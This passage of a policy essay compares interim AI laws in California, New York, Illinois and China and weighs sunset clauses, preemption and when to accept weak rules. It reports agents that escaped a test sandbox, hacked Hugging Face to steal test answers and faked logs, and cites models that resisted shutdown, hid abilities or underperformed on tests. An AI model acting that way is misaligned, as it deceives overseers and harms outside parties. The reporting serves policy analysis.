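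- In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It argued that stopping alone while rivals continued could leave the world less safe, and promised regular public reports on risk instead.
- In November 2026 OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and required a review before staff outside research could use a new model (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

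Anthropic's revision came less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law didn't prevent it, partly because Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from the framework it published to comply with SB 53, so a company can choose which of its promises become legally binding. The law can make it public when a company weakens its commitments, but any consequences have to come from critics, customers or employees.

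OpenAI's 2025 revision also shows how competition can weaken such rules without any lobbying. If each company may relax its rules when a rival does, the least careful developer could set the standard for all. One argument for adding a legal minimum to SB 53 is that it would prevent this.

### The attacks of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a secret message board, 700 joined the attack, and some faked parts of their activity logs. Anthropic, Meta and others later disclosed that their models had also entered outside companies' systems.

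OpenAI didn't have to report the attack under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold". The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state evidently didn't think the incident as a whole qualified, though the faked logs might seem to fit this last category.

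New York and Illinois later copied SB 53's duties and used almost the same definition, so their laws have the same gap. If California's reading is right, their shorter deadline of 72 hours would have made no difference, because OpenAI would have had nothing to report.

Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and has an interest in defending it, believes the bill would have covered the attack. Others agree that it would have helped. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that the state could by now have been setting up mandatory audits. Instead, in the first year of a law meant to generate evidence, the public depended on what OpenAI chose to disclose. The company let outside researchers investigate, but only on the condition that they not assess how well its safeguards had worked.

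OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. It proposed that developers monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The request fits the theory that companies subject to a rule come to want it strengthened, since OpenAI was already adding such monitoring and its rivals would have to do the same. But OpenAI was also under investigation and needed to repair its reputation. It did not ask for the power to block a release, which would have restricted it more.

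In September, within a year of the first law's passage, the lawmakers who wrote the three state laws called on the leading developers to negotiate a voluntary pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under older laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported. That could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's maximum fine. OpenAI replied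 that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

The suit was possible because SB 53 doesn't shield companies from other laws. Under its text, its duties add to those in existing law. If legislators had given developers immunity in exchange for publishing frameworks, the law would have left California with fewer ways to respond than it had before. The suit is at an early stage, and a court could decide that general consumer law is poorly suited to AI testing.

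It is too soon to judge whether the attacks will lead to stricter laws. California's legislature finished its 2026 session at the end of August, less than six weeks after OpenAI's announcement. In November Newsom presented a framework that recommends further legislation, as Varona reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. Legislators can take up its recommendations in 2027, much as the FDA's draft was ready when the elixir deaths occurred in 1937. But nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, and public attention may fade before a bill reaches a vote.

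### Preemption, campaign money and the midterms

Federal preemption has been the greatest threat to the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the House's ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption then tried to add a similar provision to the annual defense bill. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*. Congress left the provision out of the bill.

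In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, as it later did in Colorado, and threatened to withhold some federal funding. The order didn't stop states from passing frontier AI laws. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act a week later (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025), and Illinois passed its own law the following summer.

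Federal pressure may still have influenced the contents of the state laws. Supporters of preemption complain that companies face conflicting state rules, and New York weakened this complaint by adopting California's definitions. It also limited its act to models developed, deployed or operating in the state, which MultiState thinks could help the act survive a constitutional challenge. All three laws let developers meet at least some of their duties by following a federal standard that the state considers equivalent. A federal rule strong enough to qualify would then replace duplicate reporting without a fight over preemption.

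California and Illinois also restrict their own local governments. California's SB 53 overrides any rule on catastrophic risk from frontier developers that a city or county has adopted since the start of 2025, and Illinois allows only the state to regulate the subject. California objects to a federal ceiling on state rules, but SB 53 places a similar limit on its cities, including San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

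The regulated AI companies divided in the 2026 campaign, although Olson's theory predicts that a few regulated companies will unite against a rule that protects the public. Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favored light, uniform federal rules. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports safety rules. Employees sometimes disagreed with their own companies' leaders. According to Mission Local, people who worked at Anthropic and OpenAI gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to support Wiener, who was running for Congress.

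The industry's groups did poorly in the November midterms and the safety groups did well, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter Transformer. But AI didn't seem to decide many races. Democrats won both chambers by wide margins, and voters had many other reasons to punish the president's party, so the results are weak evidence that campaign money or support for AI rules changed the outcome.

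The new Congress is less likely to pass a weak federal law that blocks stricter state rules, because Democratic proposals generally let states go further. Trump can still veto a stronger federal law, and the Justice Department can keep challenging the state laws in court. For at least the next two years, American frontier developers' duties will probably depend mostly on what state legislatures add and which state laws judges leave in force.

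## China's interim measures on generative AI

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, China's first binding regulation on generative AI, took effect on August 15, 2023. Regulators have since added stricter rules on labels, AI companions and other subjects, but they do not seem to have revised the measures themselves. Most of the binding additions concern AI output to users. China's plans for keeping control of advanced AI are mostly in documents that companies don't have to follow.

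### From the draft to the final text

On November 25, 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated media. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, and Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, argues that the rules quickly became obsolete. The CAC published a draft of broader rules on April 11, 2023, took comments for a month and issued the final version in July, jointly with six other government bodies. Most of the changes to the draft made it less demanding:

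| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final measures | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ensure that it is accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective steps to improve it | Weaker |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it, retrain and report, with no three-month deadline | Weaker |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None of their own, though other laws' penalties apply | Weaker |
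| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No specific ban | Weaker |
| Users' real identities | Providers must verify them | No such duty | Weaker |
| Research and internal use | Unclear | Exempt | Narrower |
| Services based abroad | Unclear | Covered if offered to the public in China | Wider |

Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, compared the draft and final versions and concluded that several changes appeared to come from the comments of legal experts and companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. This is an inference, because the officials deliberated in private. Some of the changes were sensible regardless of who requested them. For example, a developer that trains a model on much of the internet can't ensure that all the text is accurate. But that doesn't explain why regulators removed the ban on profiling users, or the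 requirement for identity checks, which Cooley's *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) lists among the duties they dropped.

The final version also added three articles that promote the AI industry. The six bodies that issued it with the CAC included the state planning commission and the ministries of industry and science, which are responsible for developing AI as well as regulating it.

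Regulators settled these changes before they adopted the measures, so this is not a case of a rule being weakened after it passed. Most of the changes to New York's RAISE Act were also settled before adoption.

### The duties that remained

*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in full translation from AGORA, makes providers responsible for what their services generate. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that incites subversion, promotes terrorism or spreads false information. They must also use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and obtain consent for personal data where the law requires it.

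Services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. This requirement works somewhat like a license. By September 4, 2023, eleven companies had reportedly registered and received approval to offer their services to the public. None of the American state laws on frontier AI requires official approval before release. The Chinese rule is therefore stricter in form, but its purpose is mainly to control information.

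The measures do not apply to companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. An expert opinion that the CAC published also supported letting these organizations supply the technology to one another. This exemption matters for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. If a Chinese company's unreleased model did the same, the Interim Measures probably would not cover it, although other laws might.

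### What regulators added

The labeling rules are the clearest example of a duty that was strengthened. The Interim Measures required providers to label images, video and similar content under the earlier deep synthesis rules. In March 2025 the CAC issued separate labeling measures, in force since that September, which require AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry visible or embedded identifiers. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, the standards committee TC260 had published guidance on labeling methods in August 2023, so companies had two years to adjust before the stricter rule took effect.

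TC260 also issued a guide to handling emergencies at generative AI services in September 2025. It sorts incidents into four levels and asks providers to report some serious ones immediately, including data leaks that affect more than 10,000 users and serious violations of core socialist values. The guide mentions the risks of frontier models only briefly, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI.

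AI entered national law in January 2026, when an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect. University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* says the amendment mandates ethical guidelines and stronger risk assessment, while AI Safety in China says it introduced no new legal requirements. Both could be accurate if the amendment commits the government to developing such rules without itself imposing requirements on companies.

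The next major rules cover services that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users. The CAC published a draft in December 2025 and the final version, also titled interim measures, on April 10, 2026. The rules took effect on July 15 (Xinhua, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*, 2026). As in 2023, regulators softened several requirements between the draft and the final text, but they also strengthened protections for children. The draft would have allowed emotional companionship services for minors with a guardian's explicit consent (Picozza, *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI*, 2026). The final rules ban virtual partners for minors altogether (AI Safety in China, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

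In April 2026, ten government departments also told organizations working on AI to set up ethics committees. Some projects, including systems that make autonomous decisions where safety is critical, need a further review by outside experts. This review is one of the few additions that could catch a dangerous system before its release, though that depends largely on what the experts look for.

### Still interim, and still no AI law

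The Interim Measures have no expiry date and do not require a review, so they stay in force until they are repealed or replaced. They still seem to be in force. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) listed them in September as part of the current framework, and no revised version appears to have come out by December 2026. The text therefore seems to have stayed the same for at least three years. Companies nevertheless face more duties than in 2023, because regulators have added new ones in separate documents.

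A comprehensive AI law might have replaced the measures. In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, listed preparing a draft among its legislative priorities, according to Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023). In March 2026 the national legislature promised only further research on the subject in its annual report, according to Cao and Jiang's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026). The State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation in the preface to its 2026 plan, but National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) shows no AI law among the 14 drafts due to go to the legislature.

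On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the state planning commission again said that the government would speed up a comprehensive law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The government has made similar promises for more than three years, so this one is weak evidence that a law is close. Wang also said that officials would periodically review how AI rules work in practice and adjust those that no longer fit, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*. Such reviews could make the rules stricter or looser.

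### Content control and loss of control

Chinese officials take the possibility of losing control of AI seriously. In September 2024, TC260 published an AI safety framework under the CAC's guidance. It included the risk that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A second version a year later added a principle of preventing loss of control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control.

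The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is much more concrete. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and entered real systems to improve their scores. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself and may develop faster than people can foresee or control, and it calls for work on shared norms against catastrophic risks. But it also names promoting innovation as the first priority. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said the framework is not mandatory, although regulators may use it as a benchmark.

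| Document | Status | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | None |
| Labeling measures (2025) | Binding | None |
| Rules on human-like services (2026) | Binding | None; concerned with emotional harm and minors |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Policy, with mandatory standards planned for high-risk sectors | One of several listed risks |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Voluntary | Detailed |
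| Safety standard for AI agents | Being drafted; mandatory once adopted | Likely to cover agents that exceed their permissions |

Enforcement has also focused on content. In a campaign against the misuse of AI, authorities had removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts by September 2026. They targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. These figures show that the CAC can enforce its rules on a large scale, but not whether anyone checks China's strongest models for dangerous capabilities.

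Such checks have depended mainly on the companies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, was missing from a second round of domestic commitments. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) adds that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority of their own. If so, they are unlikely to do much about catastrophic risk until a binding rule requires it.

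The standard for AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, may become that rule. China's standards authority formally started work on it in July 2026. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026) reports that the standard will turn broad safety limits into requirements that regulators can test, and give them a legal basis for deciding which products may enter the market. However, the standard covers products and services for the public, so it may repeat the Interim Measures' exemption for internal use. One of the three lead drafters is China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company with its own AI business.

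In October 2026 the government also proposed export controls on advanced AI, partly to keep AI under human control. They would restrict, among other things, exports of core technology for certain models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in a model), according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The controls could limit who gets a powerful model, but would not require its developer to test it. They would also protect an industry in which China increasingly competes with the United States, so they are ambiguous evidence that the government is concerned about safety.

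### Why the rules grew in this direction

The CAC took four months to turn a draft into a rule in force, half the time the EU took to amend its AI Act. It has used this speed mainly to write a new rule for each new problem, which avoids reopening old compromises but also leaves old gaps in place. For example, nobody had to defend the exemption for internal use in 2025 or 2026, because the additions dealt with other subjects.

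The later rules also build on the system that the early ones created. Providers of human-like services must undergo security assessments and register their algorithms, and the 2026 ethics reviews are also linked to registration. This fits Pierson's account of existing agencies, since officials who have spent years checking chatbots for banned content can easily start overseeing labels or AI companions. They are less prepared to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the government could add such a test to an approval that companies already need.

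President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI after winning power from the rival party. China has no competitive elections, so its AI rules cannot be repealed that way, which may help explain why regulators have not cut back the Interim Measures since 2023. But companies still won concessions in the draft. Olson's theory about small, organized interests can apply without elections, as long as officials are willing to listen.

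*Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that Chinese regulators lack the independence to enforce rules against powerful state bodies and the businesses they support. The enforcement of content rules suggests that this claim is too strong. According to the CAC, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba all tightened their reviews during the 2026 campaign. Chinese regulators seem able to constrain large companies when the leadership cares enough about the result, so the weaker rules on frontier risk probably reflect priorities more than a general inability to enforce.

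Industrial policy is one of those priorities. The May 2026 guidelines on agents call for developers to improve at detecting and blocking improper behavior, and include a warning about "operational loss of control". They also set a goal of 70% adoption across major industries by 2027, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. Officials who have to meet that target have a reason to approve agents quickly.

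Security concerns, however, have pushed toward stricter rules. The guidelines followed a series of official warnings about OpenClaw, an open-source agent. A national database recorded 111 vulnerabilities associated with it in two weeks of April, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. Framework 3.0 came out less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and it describes a similar incident. TC260 had also published the two earlier versions in September, so the attack probably influenced the new version's content more than its timing.

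### How far the case applies elsewhere

The Chinese case shows that a government can leave an interim rule unchanged while adding many related duties elsewhere, so a researcher who tracked only the original text would miss most of the changes. It is one country's experience over about three years, and outsiders can read the published drafts but not the arguments between ministries.

China's speed is hard to match in countries where legislatures must vote on new duties and companies can challenge them in court. But AI rules in other countries could grow in the same direction. A first rule on deepfakes or chatbots could lead to more rules on the same subjects, because officials gain experience with them and the public sees the harm they cause. People who want rules on catastrophic risk therefore shouldn't assume that a growing body of AI law will eventually cover it.

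## What the evidence implies for designing and accepting interim AI rules

People who draft an interim AI rule decide what happens to it if nobody acts, who can change it, and what officials will learn from it. There are a few informative cases for most of these choices. Everyone else has to decide whether to support the rule, which is harder because it depends on probabilities that nobody has measured.

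### Sunset clauses

Whether a rule survives its sunset clause seems to depend on who will fight to renew it. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two, which covered business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using the records power to collect phone records in bulk, and Congress ended that practice when it renewed the powers in 2015. Both powers lapsed in March 2020, when Congress and President Trump could not agree on terms.

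In 1994 Congress banned many semiautomatic weapons, as well as magazines holding more than ten rounds, and accepted a ten-year expiry date to win enough votes. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The gun lobby then turned against its own bill, which failed by 90 votes to 8. The House never voted on renewal, and the ban lapsed that September.

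Security agencies used the surveillance powers and could tell Congress what they would lose if the powers expired. Nobody could point to a person the gun ban had saved, and its opponents were well organized. Grandfathering also made the ban harder to defend, because people could keep and resell the weapons and magazines they already owned. In a 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department, the criminologist Christopher Koper concluded that the large stock of grandfathered weapons and magazines had delayed the ban's effects, and that the benefits of renewing it would probably be small at best.

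An AI safety rule is closer to the gun ban, so a sunset clause on its duties would probably help its opponents. Freitas-Groff found that narrowly defeated policies often remain unenacted for decades, which suggests that a lapsed rule would also be hard to revive. A sunset clause may still be worth accepting if the rule can't pass without one. The 2015 reform also shows that an expiry date can force legislators to correct a mistake.

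Drafters can also put the expiry date on what a rule's opponents want. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the second Trump administration, proposed a federal law that would permanently require large developers to disclose how they handle safety. In exchange, states could not pass certain kinds of AI law for three years. Ball wanted those years to give the country time to consider bigger questions. The design would also leave industry, rather than the supporters of disclosure, needing to win a second vote to keep what it gained.

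### Reviews and delegated powers

A mandatory review makes officials report regularly on how a rule is working. The Montreal Protocol's expert reviews led to tighter limits because the treaty already had a fast procedure for adjusting them. Congress's auditors documented the failure of the 1976 chemicals law, but their reports led to nothing for two decades. Reviews seem most useful when somebody can act on them without a new legislative campaign.

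Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, in The Regulatory Review, want regulators to gather evidence throughout a rule's life and to examine how well they are learning. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes a similar case for AI companies' safety commitments. These are often vague and poorly justified, but Karnofsky thinks critics should pay more attention to how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions they list. Frequency alone is a poor measure, though, because a company can revise a commitment to weaken it.

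Reviews can give opponents a regular opportunity to demand cuts, as the renewal of the EPA's fees did in 2026. One safeguard is to update the rule automatically. Since 2015, for instance, Congress has required federal agencies to raise their civil fines with inflation every year. An AI law could lower its compute threshold on a fixed schedule unless the legislature voted to stop the reductions. If algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the law would cover too many models, although a revenue test would still exempt small companies.

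A regulator with the power to update the threshold could respond to events that no schedule anticipates. In a federal framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations that would apply only to developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company wants these criteria reviewed at least once a year and wants measures of capability to eventually replace computation. The spending test matters because a company can build a dangerous model without selling anything. Ball also proposed a spending test, citing Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release no product until it reaches superintelligence.

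Measures of capability also have problems. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht argues that a vague test, such as the judgment of an expert panel, leaves companies unsure whether a rule applies to them. Developers can game a precise test by making a model underperform on it. Dickens adds that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. A regulator would therefore need some discretion, which it could also use to loosen the rule, as bank regulators have done with capital requirements.

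A law could let the regulator tighten a rule alone but require a legislative vote to loosen it. That would have protected bank capital requirements, but it would have kept scientists under recombinant DNA guidelines that proved too strict. A one-way power is easier to justify for the threshold than for detailed technical requirements. A threshold that is too low subjects some harmless models to reporting duties, while one that is too high could miss a dangerous model. A federal law would need to state this power explicitly, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

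### Federal minimums and maximums

A federal minimum lets states strengthen the rules when Congress is deadlocked. Illinois could add audits to California's model because no federal maximum prevented it. State laws also helped persuade the chemical industry to support the 2016 reform.

Car emission rules show how a maximum with an exception can work. Federal law generally bars states from setting emission standards for new cars, but California can apply for waivers and other states can copy its standards. Federal regulators have repeatedly adopted standards that California tried first. But the system depends on those waivers, and Congress and President Trump revoked three of them in 2025.

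Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for a federal minimum. In 2025 he opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because it would have left the country with neither state action nor a national policy, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. On November 30, 2026, he published an outline for federal legislation that would let states go further in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him as adding that compliance should not protect a company from liability for harm. California could sue OpenAI because SB 53 gave companies no such protection.

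The drawback of a minimum is that it gives companies less reason to support the bill. In the fall of 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended it in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI law that doesn't limit regulation at some level. He said any preemption should be narrow and come with a very strong federal standard. Mowshowitz replied that the draft's standard was not strong.

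If supporters of a federal law have to accept a maximum, they can limit the damage. The maximum could cover only the duties the law imposes, start only once federal regulators have acted (as much of the preemption in the 2016 chemicals law does), and expire after a few years (as Ball proposed). No current AI law has tested this combination.

### Reporting duties

Reports can supply the evidence for a stricter rule, but only about the events that companies have to report. California's definition left out the attack on Hugging Face, and the EU's rule may have a similar weakness. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the reporting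 duty covers may partly explain this, and recommends interpreting the duty more broadly and strengthening incentives to report voluntarily.

Aviation offers a model for such incentives. Since 1976, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA program have usually been able to avoid a penalty. AI companies might report more under a similar policy. It would have to exclude reckless conduct, so that a company couldn't escape punishment for ignoring a known danger by reporting it.

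Dickens expects less from incident reports than from tests for dangerous capabilities. An incident might not happen, might go unnoticed or might come too late to help. Dickens also can't see what a duty to announce large training runs would achieve by itself, although governments would need that information to enforce a later limit on training. Dickens considers whistleblower protections close to a "free win" but expects them to have only a small effect on the risk of extinction.

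Anthropic supported disclosure laws before it supported binding rules. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the risks were now clear enough to justify rules like those for aircraft. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had disrupted cybersecurity, rather than anything a company had disclosed because of a law. California's law was then five months old, so it may still produce more useful evidence.

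### The case for accepting a weak rule

Accepting a weak rule makes most sense when no stronger bill has a realistic chance of passing. Dickens, who wants an international ban on superintelligence, still thinks weak rules are good. Endorsing SB 53 or the RAISE Act did not take support away from a rival bill, and a public statement requires little from an organization. Published tests and protected whistleblowers could also reveal a frightening incident that persuades governments to do more.

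This position has some historical support. Proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, so rejecting a modest bill may not produce a better one. In the 1930s, supporters who kept working for the compromised drug bill got a much stronger law than those who gave up on it had expected. Karnofsky's argument for starting with imperfect safety practices also applies, because research good enough to support polished rules could take decades.

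Amodei's November outline asks for much more than existing state laws, but he is willing to accept part of it. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it includes:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models
- outside evaluators inside companies, with access similar to employees'
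- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further

Amodei promised to work for as much of this as possible. He rejects a general pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and says the voluntary ones have often been revealing, but he doubts a legal requirement would stop an unwilling company from gaming them.

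### The case for holding out

People who think advanced AI could soon escape human control may see partial rules as a distraction. Senator Bernie Sanders compares the situation to driving toward a cliff, where a driver should brake, not just ease off the gas (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set rules and a process for reviewing models, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

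Critics of Amodei's outline think it could make a dangerous situation look safe. Common Dreams quotes Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, who argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do in the future, so approving models one at a time would give companies an official endorsement without making the models safer. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them, because the only federal bill it had promoted was the draft that would have overridden some state laws.

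Leicht adds a political argument against small requests, despite thinking it is too early for comprehensive rules. Advocates who call AI the greatest danger in history and then ask for minor disclosures sound inconsistent. Politicians who want to lead on an issue usually want a solution to campaign for, so small requests might attract votes but few politicians willing to champion them.

The main problem with holding out is that the strong bill may never pass. According to the Los Angeles Times article, the Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress. Democrats will control the next one, but President Trump could still veto a ban. Casar has shown some willingness to take a smaller step. In November he said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI, should be a priority and might win Republican votes. That bill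 would be narrow but strict, unlike a broad law that requires little.

### The case against early rules

Ball argues that detailed rules on how developers should reduce frontier risks would probably cause more problems than they solve, because nobody yet knows how those risks will develop. Courts can already hold AI companies liable under ordinary law, and disclosure can inform the public in the meantime. Leicht points out that the EU first designed its AI Act around particular uses of AI, then added rules for general-purpose models and had to adapt those rules when developers changed how they built models.

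Evidence that laws last strengthens this argument, since a mistaken rule could survive for decades. The Sanders and Casar bill shows how hard it is to define the danger in advance. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill would ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits. One is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models have. The magazine concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already use. That result may suit supporters of a pause but not legislators who think they are banning only a future technology.

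Waiting has risks too. Courts usually award damages after harm has happened, which is little help if a catastrophe kills the people who would have sued or bankrupts the company. Leicht concedes that by the time AI's effects show up in economic data, it may be too late to respond. Neither Ball nor Leicht opposes every early rule, and both support disclosure. Their argument is much stronger against detailed technical requirements than against a duty to report incidents.

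### A simple decision rule

The choice between accepting and holding out depends on four quantities. Let w be the value of the weak rule by itself, and s the value that a strong rule would add. Let p1 be the chance of getting the strong rule if the weak one passes, and p0 the chance if it doesn't. Accepting the weak rule is worth w + p1 × s, and rejecting it is worth p0 × s. It is therefore better to accept if:

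w > (p0 − p1) × s

Suppose the strong rule is worth ten times as much as the weak one, so w = 1 and s = 10. Supporters of strong regulation should then accept the weak rule unless its passage cuts the strong rule's chance by more than 10 percentage points. If the chance falls from 30% to 25%, accepting is worth 3.5 and rejecting is worth 3. If it falls to 15%, accepting is worth only 2.5.

With these values, it is never worth holding out for a strong rule that has less than a 10% chance of passing, because the weak rule can't reduce that chance by more than 10 points. People who want to hold out need to believe that the strong rule is fairly likely to pass, or that it is worth far more than ten times as much as the weak one. Someone who expects a ban to prevent human extinction could reasonably value it that highly. If s is 100, holding out is worthwhile when the weak rule would reduce the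 strong rule's chance by just over one point.

The formula slightly overstates the case for acceptance if the strong rule would include everything in the weak one. Rejecting the weak rule would then be worth p0 × (w + s). With a 30% chance of the strong rule, the break-even drop would fall from 10 points to 7.

The weak rule's own value can also be negative. A federal law that required safety plans but canceled stronger state laws might have a value of w = −0.5. It would be worth accepting only if it raised the chance of getting the strong rule by more than 5 percentage points, which is unlikely for a law that also stops states from experimenting.

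A company that dislikes both rules can make the opposite calculation. If the weak rule would cost it 1 and the strong rule another 10, it should support the weak rule when doing so lowers the strong rule's chance of passing by more than 10 percentage points. Industry support for a weak bill is therefore a reason to check how the bill would affect later laws. But it doesn't prove that companies are trying to block stronger rules, since they may also want uniform rules or want to bind their less careful rivals.

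### Short timelines and limited time

A strong rule is useful only if it passes before the danger arrives, so p0 and p1 should measure the chance of passing it in time. Suppose the strong rule has a 10% chance of passing each year without the weak one. If the weak rule passes, legislators refuse to consider anything further for two years. After that, better evidence and experienced staff raise the strong rule's chance to 15% a year. With w = 1 and s = 10, the best choice depends on how much time is left:

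| Years left | Chance without the weak rule | Chance with the weak rule | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | Equal |
| 2 | 19% | 0% | Hold out |
| 3 | 27% | 15% | Hold out |
| 5 | 41% | 39% | Accept |
| 10 | 65% | 73% | Accept |

With ten years left, the weak rule has time to make up for the delay it causes. With two or three years left, it mostly uses up time the strong rule needed. With less than a year left, the strong rule has so little chance of passing that accepting the weak one is better again. According to The Decoder, Amodei wrote in June that powerful AI could arrive within one or two years. Anyone who shares that forecast has a reason to be wary of a gradual approach, including the one Amodei favors.

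These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumed two-year delay. If the weak rule caused no delay, accepting it would be better at every horizon in the table. The American record doesn't show whether such delays occur. Illinois went further than New York within months, but no state has yet tightened its own law.

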